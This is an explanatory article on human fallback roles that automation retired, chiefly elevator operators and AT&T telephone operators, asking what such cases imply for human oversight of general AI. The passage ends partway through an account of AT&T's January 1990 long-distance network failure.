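# Human fallback roles that ended after automation, and whether the same could happen with general AI

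## What does it mean to retire a human fallback?

A human fallback is a person whose job is to take over, or to limit the harm, when an automatic system fails. Airline pilots do this when an autopilot disconnects, and control-room staff in chemical plants do it when an automatic controller can no longer control the process. Many such jobs have survived decades of improvement in the machines they back up, but in a few fields the person who ran the machine or stood by it is gone. Elevators run without attendants, telephone exchanges connect calls without switchboard operators, some metro trains have no driver, and many financial exchanges have closed the floors where traders shouted their orders.

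These cases bear on whether the human fallback role could also end with general AI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including supervising, repairing and designing other systems. Many of the reasons people give for staying involved with such systems are practical, and practical reasons can stop applying. The earlier cases can help show how that happens and what has to be true first.

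### Five jobs around one machine

Take the barrier at the exit of a parking garage. Five people may have something to do with it.

- The operator raises and lowers the arm for each car. The booth where this person sits is the operating post, the place from which someone directly runs or watches one machine.
- The fallback appears once the barrier has a motor and a ticket reader. An attendant stays in the booth, does nothing for most cars, and lifts the arm by hand when the motor jams.
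- The remote supervisor sits in a call center, watches the cameras of many garages and answers the intercom. Some can open the arm from their desks. Others can only tell the driver what to try.
- The maintainer tests the barrier and repairs it after a breakdown.
- The regulator never touches the arm, but sets the rules for it and may forbid the owner to leave it unattended.

One person can hold several of these jobs, and automation can remove one while leaving the rest. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. The attendant in the booth probably also gives directions and notices when somebody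 is breaking into a car. These are residual duties, things the person did that the machine never took over.

### Retirement and relocation

Full retirement means the operating post is empty in normal running and nobody stands ready to fill it when the machine fails. Relocation means someone still performs the fallback duty from elsewhere, such as a control room or a call center. The two look alike on site because the post is empty in both cases.

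A human fallback is retired when nobody stands ready to take over the machine's task if it fails. Suppose a barrier arm jams with a car behind it. If a call-center worker can open it, the owner has relocated the fallback. If the driver has to call a repair firm that comes in the afternoon, the owner has retired it. A maintenance contract does not count as a fallback, because the repairer restores the machine but does not do its work in the meantime.

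Owners can retire a human fallback more easily when the machine has a safe state, a condition it can reach by itself and in which a failure does little further harm. The safe state is usually standing still. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but noted that somebody or something must stabilize an aircraft in flight instead.

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, makes a similar distinction. It sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. According to the CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the standard, Level 3 systems are designed on the assumption that a "fallback-ready user", a qualified person, will respond when the vehicle signals for help or plainly malfunctions. Level 4 and 5 systems are not. The glossary allows this user to be inside or outside the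 vehicle, and a remote user counts as relocation in the sense used here.

Remote help is harder to classify when the helper does not drive. The latest revision of the standard, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, defines remote driving and remote assistance as separate functions. A remote driver who waits to take the controls is clearly a relocated fallback. In remote assistance, a person at a distance helps a vehicle that otherwise drives itself, and whether the human fallback has been retired depends on the task. The vehicle may have no one ready to steer it but still have someone ready to decide how it should get past a blocked lane. Calling such a vehicle "unstaffed" is therefore unclear unless one specifies which tasks still rely on a person.

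### The practical reasons for human presence

A reason for keeping people involved is instrumental if their involvement improves results. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play in an automated decision. That list and Bainbridge's paper together give six instrumental reasons: catching errors, rescue, handling exceptions, reassurance, answerability and keeping skills alive.

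The most familiar job of a human fallback is catching errors. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud, send out questionnaires and, if no reply came, begin taking money from wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. Human review seems to have been much better than none, though 44 percent is still a poor error rate. The comparison is also rough, since reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases.

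In a rescue, a person steps in after the machine has failed, as when a pilot pulls the aircraft out of a dive that the autopilot began, or an attendant frees a driver from the garage. Handling exceptions is different because the machine may be working as designed. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it.

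A human fallback can reassure users. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Passengers don't benefit from a safe machine they refuse to use, so a person who reassures them can improve results without ever touching the controls. Because reassurance depends on what users believe, this reason for keeping a person can last many years after the technical need ends, or disappear without any change in the machine.

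Answerability means that someone can explain what happened and bear responsibility for it. Crootof and colleagues accept this role for a person who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They call a person who lacks these a "liability sponge", a term borrowed from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that arrangements with a person in the loop often fail in ways outside that person's control, and that British and European law may then make a scapegoat of whoever was nearest.

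The last reason is to keep skills alive for the future. Bainbridge noted that manual skills deteriorate without use, and feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This reason depends on the others, because preserving the skill of running a machine by hand has little practical point unless somebody may one day have to run it, repair it or design its successor.

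A person who values human agency for its own sake has another reason to keep people involved, however reliable the automated system is. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It’s an Ethical Position* takes a related view, calling human involvement a moral decision rather than a temporary safeguard.

### The argument for withdrawal

The case for ending a fallback role, once the machine is good enough, has a simple form:

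1. Organizations keep people in the role only because their presence produces better results.
2. The machine now produces equal results alone.
3. Therefore the reason for keeping people in the role has ended.

The first premise often misdescribes how organizations behave. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles for people, including protecting jobs and deliberately slowing a system down, and Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a person present even if performance suffers somewhat. But many people do hold the position the premise describes, and for them the argument has force. A fallback who adds nothing costs money and may add mistakes. The legal scholar Orly Lobel argued in 2022 that the law should sometimes prohibit people from entering the loop, where their entry would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error. Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban when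 they wrote, but could easily imagine one soon.

The second premise is the weak point. "Equal results" nearly always means equal on average, such as the same number of accidents per million trips or errors per thousand decisions. The first premise covers six reasons, and equal average results do not show that all six have lapsed.

In the garage example, with invented numbers, an old barrier jams ten times a year and the attendant clears each jam in two minutes, so drivers lose twenty minutes in all. A new barrier with no attendant jams once a year, for twenty minutes. The yearly total is the same, but a twenty-minute jam can hold up an ambulance in a way that ten short ones would not, so the need for rescue remains. The total also leaves out whether customers feel safe in an empty garage at night, and who answers to them when the arm comes down on a car.

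The machine alone also has to be compared with the machine and a person working together, because that is the arrangement an owner would be giving up. Showing that the machine does as well as a person working alone is not enough. The pair may do better than either alone, as the Michigan figures suggest, or worse. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person and a machine together form a new system with its own failures, and that nobody can predict its performance by adding up the strengths of the parts.

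A sound version of the argument would therefore have to show, for each reason for having a human fallback, that the need no longer arises, that the machine now meets it, or that someone elsewhere does. Only the first two count toward full retirement. For example, a barrier that springs open when its power fails removes much of the need for rescue, but it doesn't reduce the need for someone to be answerable.

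### How seldom automation ends an occupation

Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. He could attribute the decline and disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Because the census merges occupations that become too small, Bessen checked every 1950 occupation that had since been renamed or absorbed into a broader category.

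Many other occupations disappeared in those sixty years, and the result depends on how Bessen classifies the causes. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for their service fell, and telegraph operators because newer technology made the telegraph obsolete. Bessen counts neither as automation, by which he means that machines take over the worker's tasks while customers keep buying the same service. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives secondhand totals of 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence, compared with the one lost to automation.

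Bessen also excludes self-service, such as airport kiosks where travelers do the ticket agent's work. The distinction is not sharp, because an elevator passenger who presses a button does a small part of the operator's old job.

The count is so low because nearly all the automation of the period was partial, with machines taking over some of an occupation's tasks and leaving others. Unlike complete automation, partial automation does not necessarily remove jobs, even when very little of the work is left. Bessen notes that during the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Each yard needed a fiftieth of the former labor, so total work could grow only if output grew more than fiftyfold. Cloth became so cheap that demand rose by that much.

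Expert opinion about what machines could do was a poor guide to which occupations would disappear. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with existing technology, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen found that none had been completely automated.

Telephone operators do not count as a second case on Bessen's measure, although Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that mechanical switching eliminated most of these jobs in the United States. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use the same technology as their example of automation that affects all the tasks of an occupation. Bessen's measure excludes operators because the occupation still existed in 2010 and much of the replacement came before 1950, when the count starts.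 The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 14,890 telephone operators in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* and 4,600 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Bessen treats their decline as partial automation in which one occupation gave way to another, with fewer operators and more receptionists.

The remaining telephone operators still have fallback duties. *Telephone Operators*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists tasks that include monitoring the automated system for collect calls, stepping in when a caller needs assistance, and helping people who cannot dial or who face an emergency. Part of the role has therefore survived the loss of most of the jobs, if the test is who stands ready when the machine fails.

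Bessen counted occupations, however, not fallback roles. An occupation can disappear from the census while its emergency duties pass to a call center, and one railway can remove the drivers from its trains while the country still employs thousands of train drivers. The figure of one in 271 measures how rarely automation eliminates a whole occupation, not how often owners have removed the person from a particular post or whether anyone still provides backup.

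The count also covers only past automation. In a column on the same research, Bessen warned that recent experience does not necessarily predict the future and that new artificial intelligence might have a different effect. The paper itself described complete automation as unlikely in more than a few occupations in the near term. A decade later, *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) includes the complete obsolescence of human labor among the scenarios worth preparing for.

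## Why did elevator operators outlast the automatic elevator by half a century?

Elevator operator is the only occupation in Bessen's count that automation ended, yet the job survived for decades after engineers had built an elevator that could run without an operator. By about 1900, the American manufacturer Otis was selling homeowners an elevator that needed no regular attendant, but office buildings didn't get one until 1950. In the years between, engineers automated the operator's duties one at a time, and building owners kept hiring operators for cars that could already stop at the right floor on their own.

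### What the operator did

The operator of a hand-controlled elevator started and stopped the car, controlled its direction, and "leveled" it by bringing its floor even with the landing, according to the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Federal Wage System Job Grading Standard for Elevator Operating, 5438* (1969), a job description for government employees. The operator also opened and closed the doors by hand, told visitors where to find an office, and reported doors that did not close properly.

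Operators had difficulty stopping a fast-moving car level with the floor by eye. According to *Otis Elevator Company*, a centenary history of the firm, the hydraulic elevators of the late nineteenth century could travel faster than an operator could control, so they ran at no more than 600 or 700 feet per minute, about seven or eight miles an hour.

Operators also decided where to stop. Buzzers or lights showed them which floors had passengers waiting, and they could skip those floors when the car was full. Their job included keeping order. The Massachusetts Board of Elevator Regulations' rules, *Operation of Non-Automatic Elevators*, instruct operators to prevent crowding and scuffling, and to stay at their post while the car moves so that they can stop it quickly in an emergency.

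Those rules leave operators little to do once a car has stopped by itself. Operators must shut off the power, call the person in charge, keep calm, and tell passengers to wait inside until help arrives. They may not attempt repairs or release a safety device. Passengers stuck between floors therefore depended on someone outside the car even when an operator was inside with them.

### How machines took over each duty

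The architectural historian Lee Gray traces the first step toward automatic elevators, the push button, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in the trade magazine Elevator World. In John Clark's design, patented in 1886, the rider held a button down until the car reached the right floor, so a person still judged when to stop. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor that needed only one press. But while anyone was aboard, a switch under the car's floor disabled the buttons on the landings, so the elevator could serve only one passenger or group at a time.

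The Otis engineer John Ihlder made the idea commercial with a system he filed to patent in 1897. A chain from the motor turned a drum, and the drum's position showed how far the car had traveled. Contacts on the drum slowed the car as it neared the chosen floor and then stopped it. Any open door broke the circuit, so the car could not move. In a 1902 brochure, Otis promised that a child could run it safely.

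A committee of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, examined one of these elevators that year. According to Elevator World, the committee observed that the designer of an attended elevator could leave much to the operator's judgment. The designer of an automatic one had to plan for every combination of events, because the riders were unskilled and nobody was nearby to correct mistakes. The committee tried every combination it could think of on a working machine and recommended a medal.

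Leveling the car with the floor was the next duty to be automated. Otis developed self-leveling in 1915, and by the early 1920s it allowed accurate stops at high speed. With signal control, introduced in 1924, the operator worked the doors and pressed buttons for the floors passengers requested, and the elevator stopped automatically at those floors and for people waiting in the halls. According to Otis's centenary history, the system could stop accurately from twice the speed an operator could manage by hand. If that is right, machines could already drive elevators better than operators could a quarter of a century before offices gave up their operators.

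In May 1925, three Otis engineers applied for patents on a version with no operator, which became known as collective control. The controller stored every call, and the car picked up everyone going the same way, so strangers could share it. In a group of cars, only one answered each call. Passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves, although Otis already fitted powered doors to the version with an operator. Gray found no explanation for the difference but suggests that powered doors of the time may have seemed unsafe without an operator.

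In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Otis engineer Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948. A door that closes by itself also needs a way to detect people in the doorway. By 1954 some doors had a rubber edge that held them open when a passenger touched it, and Otis (1960) advertised electronic doors that reversed before touching anyone.

Detecting a crowded car was harder to automate than it might seem. Devices that weighed the car and made it skip further calls when full existed by 1953, but the elevator consultant Charles Lerch considered them unsatisfactory because passengers' weights vary and the mechanisms were hard to keep accurate. Lerch's own patent measured occupied floor space instead. The car's floor was made of sprung panels with a small switch beside each spring, and the car stopped accepting calls once passengers were standing on most of the panels. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations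 in Elevator Cab Design* notes that Lerch's drawings still include an operator, although the device was meant for elevators without one.

Recorded voices took over some of what operators used to say to riders. Westinghouse installed its "Phantom Voice" in a New York office building in 1954, and Otis introduced a competing system in 1955. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes messages that asked riders to press a button or let go of the doors, and one intended for when a fault had stopped the car, which began "Be calm".

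By then a few office buildings had combined most of these parts. The Atlantic Refining Company's building in Dallas opened with self-service elevators in 1950. According to Southeastern Architecture (2011), it was the first new office building to have them. The California Company Building in New Orleans opened in October 1950 with four.

### Keeping a person in an automatic elevator

Before that, owners had several ways to automate an elevator and still employ someone to run it. One was "dual control", in which a switch changed the car from hand operation to push buttons. An operator drove it during the morning, noon and evening rush hours, and passengers ran it themselves the rest of the day, so one part-time employee was enough. The arrangement only makes sense if owners trusted the machine to carry people safely but doubted that it could carry enough of them during rush hours.

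Elevators with signal control still had an operator all day, and the operator had something close to a fallback role. The control panel in the Otis patents of February 1925 included a switch to stop the car in an emergency, another to bring in a second motor if the main one failed, and a third, behind glass, that let the car run with its doors open during a fire. Elevator World takes these switches as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator completely from large buildings.

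A third Otis system, for department stores, stopped at every floor automatically. The operator started the car, worked the doors and announced what was for sale. The residual duties had become a large part of the job in these stores.

The most radical compromise came from Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor who applied for a patent in May 1950 and received it in 1952. Shirley thought operatorless elevators were impractical in office buildings with heavy traffic, but he also saw that an operator took up room a passenger could use. He proposed putting a television camera and a two-way speaker in each car and seating the operator at a console, preferably on the first floor. When passengers got in, the operator would ask where they were going, press the button for them and send the car off.

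This would have been a clear case of relocation, with one operator working from the lobby and able to serve several cars. But Shirley kept a person to press the buttons, the part of the work that least needed one. Passengers could do that themselves, and in some elevators in Dallas and New Orleans they already did. Some New York elevators did have cameras by 1963, but doormen used them to watch for strangers.

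### Why owners waited

Technical limits explain much of the delay, at least in tall buildings. In *Vertical Traffic* (1936), Bernstein reported that most of the 950 passenger elevators in the New York borough of Queens were automatic, as were nearly 60 percent of those in the Bronx. Manhattan still relied mainly on operators. Bernstein expected that to continue for years because the automatic elevators of the day suited private houses and small apartment buildings rather than skyscrapers.

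Lewis's *Elevator control system*, a patent application filed for Westinghouse in April 1929, describes how a whole bank of elevators in a busy building could run without attendants. The application does not show that such a system was installed and working, and the timing was terrible for new installations. The New Orleans building of 1950 ended what Southeastern Architecture calls two decades of dormancy in the city's commercial construction. Owners also had little reason to replace their existing elevators, which lasted a long time. According to Otis's history, no gearless electric machine, a type the firm introduced in 1903, was known to have worn out.

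Passengers' unease is the more popular explanation. Henn's radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* describes early riders who stepped in, saw no operator and walked straight out. The best evidence comes from 1954, when The New Yorker wrote that the public was still "leery" of self-service elevators, and that operators would run most of the new automatic ones until owners were convinced that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. The main reason to have an operator in those buildings was to reassure passengers.

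Fear probably delayed the change by some years in buildings where the equipment was ready, but it can't account for fifty years. People in Queens and the Bronx had accepted automatic elevators by the 1930s. During a 1936 strike of New York operators, tenants quickly learned to run the push-button cars on their own, according to *Horns and Claws* in The Harvard Crimson. That source is a student's humorous column about Park Avenue, so it deserves limited weight, but it fits the figures from the boroughs.

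Wages gave owners an early reason to switch to automatic elevators. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building owners that two elevators running day and night would generally need four operators, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. Otis sold elevators, so the estimate may be high. It also assumed very long hours, because four people can staff two cars around the clock only by working 84 hours a week each, unless one car stops at night. With a forty-hour week, the same coverage takes more than eight people.

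By 1963 the saving per operator was much larger. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a Real Time 1960s page written as a news report from that November, says the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That is roughly $6,150 a year for each operator, against $1,000 in Morgan's estimate, though prices in general had risen too. The building had opened in 1931 with 58 signal-control elevators, which Popular Science called electrical robots, and had employed people to run them for more than thirty years.

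### Did the 1945 strike end the job?

In a popular story, a strike ended the elevator operator's job. Gizmodo wrote that New York's operators walked out in 1945 and that driverless elevators then replaced them for good. Henn more cautiously says that after the strike, owners demanded a change and manufacturers set out to win over the public.

On September 24, 1945, 11,000 operators and other maintenance workers went on strike in 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a dispatch in New Zealand's Timaru Herald. The same newspaper's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945) reported that about 250,000 clothing workers were idle by the second day. The operators' union, 32BJ SEIU, says in *Our History* that the strike lasted six days and that about 1.5 million New Yorkers would not cross the picket lines or climb the stairs.

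Parziale (2021), a thesis on the strike, emphasizes how firmly workers in other trades respected the picket lines. Automatic elevators would have spared people the stairs, but garment workers who refused to cross a picket line would still have stayed out.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that the 1945 strike was the turning point. New York's operators had also struck in 1936, for a fortnight and across 2,500 buildings, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Compromise Agreement*, but the skyscrapers kept their operators. When the Woolworth Building in Manhattan modernized its elevators in 1947, it chose signal control, which still needed an operator in every car. The first operatorless office elevators appeared in Dallas and New Orleans, and Elevator World (2023) describes installations as still comparatively few in 1953.

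Real Time 1960s reports that Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, said New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. These are a union leader's round numbers, reported secondhand, but even a large error would leave most of the decline well after 1950. The Empire State Building did not plan to start replacing its cars until December 1963, eighteen years after the strike.

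The strike may still have made owners more eager to get rid of operators. Otis's orders in 1946 were 42 percent above their previous peak, in 1929. The company attributed this to pent-up demand for new elevators and modernization, which would be expected after a depression and a war. New buildings, better doors and rising wages explain the change of the 1950s without the strike.

### Who helps when an elevator fails now?

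Rules now require equipment to guard against much of what operators once had to watch for. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires that an overloaded car cannot start normally, that every elevator has a governor to prevent excessive speed, and that a car hanging from ropes or chains has at least two independent ropes or chains. The details are in technical standards, of which the Council of the European Union's latest count is 14. In the United States, code text reproduced in Avire's *Elevator Emergency Communication* requires the device that detects people in the doorway to check itself before the doors begin to close. If the check fails, the doors may close only with reduced force.

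When something else fails, the usual response is to stop the car. A stopped car is safe because the shaft keeps out most hazards. Fire is the main exception. Firefighters in the United States can take over a car with a key and run it by hand, and Nichols notes that newer building codes encourage using elevators to evacuate buildings taller than 420 feet.

Passengers stuck in an elevator still need someone to talk to. European rules require a two-way link that gives permanent contact with a rescue service. Malta's regulator, the MCCAA, says in *Emergency Alarm System (Auto dialer)* that the alarm must work before passengers may use the elevator. The person who answers must be able to send help but need not know how to operate the elevator.

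Automation has replaced some of the operator's other duties less well. A Los Angeles operator interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *When You Need a Lift* had caught a fainting pregnant woman and broken the fall of a heart patient, which nobody can do by telephone. Operators had also kept order, and better machinery could not relieve passengers' fear of who might get in with them. In 1963, some young women in New York were so afraid of this that they would not board an empty automatic car and waited until half a dozen people were inside.

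An operator who felt a car behaving oddly could refuse to move it. Noticing trouble now depends on inspectors and on passengers who bother to report it. After reviewing the city's public housing, which has more than 3,000 elevators, the New York City Department of Investigation recommended testing the devices that monitor the brakes every month and allowing call-center staff to escalate reports of dangerous conditions.

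Elevators are very safe. *Elevators* (2000), a public radio commentary, reported about fifteen deaths a year in 45 billion passenger trips, or one per three billion. The figure is old and unsourced. It also doesn't show that removing operators made elevators safer, which would require a comparable figure from the years when operators were common.

A few operators remain in New York apartment buildings whose residents like having them, and some of the city's subway stations kept theirs for a long time. Everywhere else, nobody stands by to drive the car by hand. If an elevator breaks down, passengers take another car or the stairs until a mechanic comes. The operator's smaller job of calming the people inside and calling for help has moved to emergency lines, where one person now covers many buildings in many cases. Rescue hardly changed, because rescuers came from outside the car even when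 it had an operator.

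## Why did it take ninety years to replace telephone operators?

In March 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, finished replacing its local operators at midnight on June 4, 1978, when Santa Catalina Island in California switched to dial service. Building owners had kept operators in elevators that could already run without them, but AT&T waited because the machines were no better than its operators for almost thirty years and, for decades after that, paid off only in places with enough subscribers.

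Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) traced this history in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. AT&T was a regulated monopoly that made its own equipment, so another firm might have automated at a different speed.

### A call by hand and a call by dial

In a large city around 1920, a caller lifted the handset, which closed a circuit to the telephone exchange (the building where a neighborhood's lines met) and lit a lamp in front of an "A" operator. She plugged her headset into the caller's line and asked for the number, which was an exchange name followed by four digits.

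Sometimes the A operator could connect the two lines herself, but more often she passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. A call to another exchange also needed a trunk line, which joins two exchanges, and a third operator might have to find a free one. The A operator then monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. At peak times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

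With a Strowger switch, the caller dials the number instead of asking an operator for it. If the number is 4725, dialing 4 sends four electrical pulses down the line, and each pulse lifts a metal arm in the exchange by one step. At the fourth level, the arm sweeps sideways until it reaches a free path to a second switch, which the 7 moves in the same way. The last two digits move the arm of a final switch up two levels and across five contacts, to the line with that number. The exchange then rings the telephone, or returns a busy tone if someone is using it.

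The automatic switch took over connecting lines and ringing phones, but it could not look up a number for a caller who knew only a name, or help a caller in trouble.

### Why AT&T waited until 1917

Strowger's company sold its switches to independent telephone companies, especially for small rural exchanges where manual service was hard to provide around the clock. In the early 1900s, a few dozen AT&T exchanges bought a 100-line automatic system, without success. AT&T's 10,000-line system in 1903 neither saved much money nor gave better service. In 1904, the company's chief engineer considered the future of automatic exchanges in its system more or less uncertain.

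Operators set a high standard. By 1905, according to an internal AT&T history, manual service was fast, accurate and dependable in exchange areas of almost every size. The company also doubted that subscribers could practically control a complicated system "without the supervision of a skilled operator". In 1902, the Franklin Institute's committee had raised a similar concern about unskilled riders using push-button elevators.

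AT&T needed another decade or so of laboratory work, field trials and visits to its competitors' exchanges before automatic switching could match operators on connection times and errors. In 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut operating needs by 70 to 80 percent. They advised smaller cities to keep manual service.

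AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The Depression slowed the work, and wartime limits on copper nearly stopped it, but neither lasted long enough to explain a sixty-year delay.

The machines therefore had to perform as well as operators, but meeting that standard didn't determine when a particular exchange would switch to them. After the 1917 recommendation, AT&T still had to prepare for failures of the new equipment and persuade the managers of its regional companies, who doubted both its reliability and the savings.

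### Why the largest cities converted first

In a network with N subscribers, each can call N − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. A city with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion.

Feigenbaum and Gross build their explanation on this. In their model, manual service for N subscribers costs *a* for each possible connection, or about *a*N²/2 in total. If a machine lowers *a* to *a′*, the company saves (*a* − *a′*)N²/2, which it has to weigh against the fixed cost of the equipment. It saves a hundred times as much in a city with ten times as many subscribers. As the equipment improves, automation becomes profitable in smaller places, but a town far below the threshold size may not get it for decades.

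The work grew more slowly than the square of the number of telephones, because people call only a few of the numbers available to them. Census figures in the same paper show that the number of American telephones rose about fivefold between 1902 and 1917, while the industry's workforce slightly more than tripled. These national totals mix cities with villages and cover all employees, so costs may still have climbed steeply inside the largest cities. Operators there had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the board, and more calls had to pass through several operators.

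The order in which cities converted fits the argument well. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked nearly 3,000 cities, leaving out New York, by their population in 1910. By 1940 at least part of the telephone service was automatic in:

- 98 percent of the 50 largest cities
- 79 percent of those ranked 51 to 100
- 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500
- 7 percent of the rest.

The last group mattered because many Americans lived in small places. In 1940, 43.5 percent of the population was still rural. Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it replaced its operators in 1978.

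Labor problems also pushed AT&T toward automation. Its internal history lists rising wages, a shortage of operators and the complexity of manual service as reasons for the change. AT&T partly caused the shortage by hiring almost only young, white, American-born women, and no Black operators until after 1940. Operators went on strike nearly a hundred times between 1900 and 1920, and some of the strikes cut off most of a city's telephone service.

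Cities where operators had a union by 1920 were about 10 percentage points more likely to have begun converting by 1940, after allowing for population. The separate effect of strikes is less certain. Feigenbaum and Gross report in their study of what happened to the operators that population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of the other variables. As with New York's elevators, labor disputes may have hastened the change in some places, but they don't explain its overall course.

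### Taking the job apart

Connecting a call is a narrow task, but much of AT&T's business depended on the operators who did it. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude in the 2023 revision of their paper on the company, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, that even a narrowly defined task can be hard to automate if it interacts with many others. Before AT&T could replace A operators with machines, it had to find another way to do the rest of their work, or do without it.

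Telephone numbers were one obstacle. Callers had always given the exchange by name, and a dial has only ten positions. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name and then the rest of the number. That required new telephones and new directories. The automatic equipment also had to send calls to, and receive them from, the many exchanges that were still manual.

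To automate, AT&T needed new methods for monitoring calls and helping callers, and new staff to maintain the switches. It also had to change its accounts, because it was replacing wages with capital costs, and it needed regulators' approval to raise its rates. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the conversion took a few minutes. Usually at midnight on a Saturday, technicians cut the wires to the manual switchboards and connected the automatic switches.

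Callers also had to learn to dial, and companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. In Bessen's terms, dialing was partly self-service, and not all customers were willing to do it. When the New York Telephone Company brought dial service to Wall Street in 1924, the banker J. P. Morgan refused to use it, so the company laid a special line to his office for manual service.

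In 1930 dial telephones unexpectedly appeared in the offices of US senators. The Senate passed a resolution demanding manual telephones instead, according to a newspaper report that Feigenbaum and Gross cite. They use the episode to show that the technology needed users' acceptance. Callers could object to dialing even if the switches worked.

Operators kept the work that the switches couldn't do, including long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Automating other jobs also left duties for someone else to pick up. The operators' remaining work required more experience. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940.

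The total number of operators fell much less than one might expect from the engineers' forecast for a converted exchange. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, although the share of AT&T's telephones on dial almost doubled in that decade. Meanwhile, the number of operators running private switchboards in other businesses rose from 23,000 to 41,000. The combined total fell by only about 5 percent.

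The larger decline came later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 4,600 remaining operators in 2023, and part of their work is still to help callers when the automatic system cannot.

### What happened to the women who lost the work

In their second study, Feigenbaum and Gross looked separately at what happened to women who were already operators and to younger women who might have become operators. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all at once.

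Women are difficult to follow from one census to the next because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years, from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women from the same neighborhoods.

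After a conversion, an operator was about 8 percentage points less likely to hold the same kind of job ten years later. Because most operators soon left the job anyway, that is about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Women over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, a conversion made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely.

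A smaller survey by the US Women's Bureau, published in 1933, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after being displaced, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, such as shops and offices. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterward.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared younger women's employment in 261 cities that had converted by 1940 and more than 2,500 that had not, before and after each conversion. The number of young operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent. Yet the share of young women with jobs hardly changed, because more of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses.

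The estimate for young women's employment is close to zero but not very precise. At the 5 percent significance level, it is consistent with a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The evidence of harm to experienced operators is stronger than the evidence that the young women who came after them escaped it.

The conversions also cut off the supply of people who could do the work by hand. Large numbers of young women had trained as operators every year, but the workforce became smaller and older. Bainbridge's worry about the loss of manual skills in industrial plants applies at least as well to telephone exchanges.

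### The collapse of January 1990

AT&T's long-distance network began to fail on the afternoon of January 15, 1990. The news site btw.media reconstructs the failure in detail, based largely on AT&T's own technical account.

At about 2:30 p.m., a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It signaled neighboring switches to stop sending it calls, took no new calls for four to six seconds, and recovered as designed. It then began sending out calls again. Each neighboring switch had a processor that needed a few seconds to record that the New York switch was back. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they could damage the processor's data and force it to restart.

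Each switch had a backup processor, but the backup ran the same software and could fail in the same way. If both processors failed, the switch went out of service. When it recovered, it sent messages to neighboring switches and could trigger the same fault in them.

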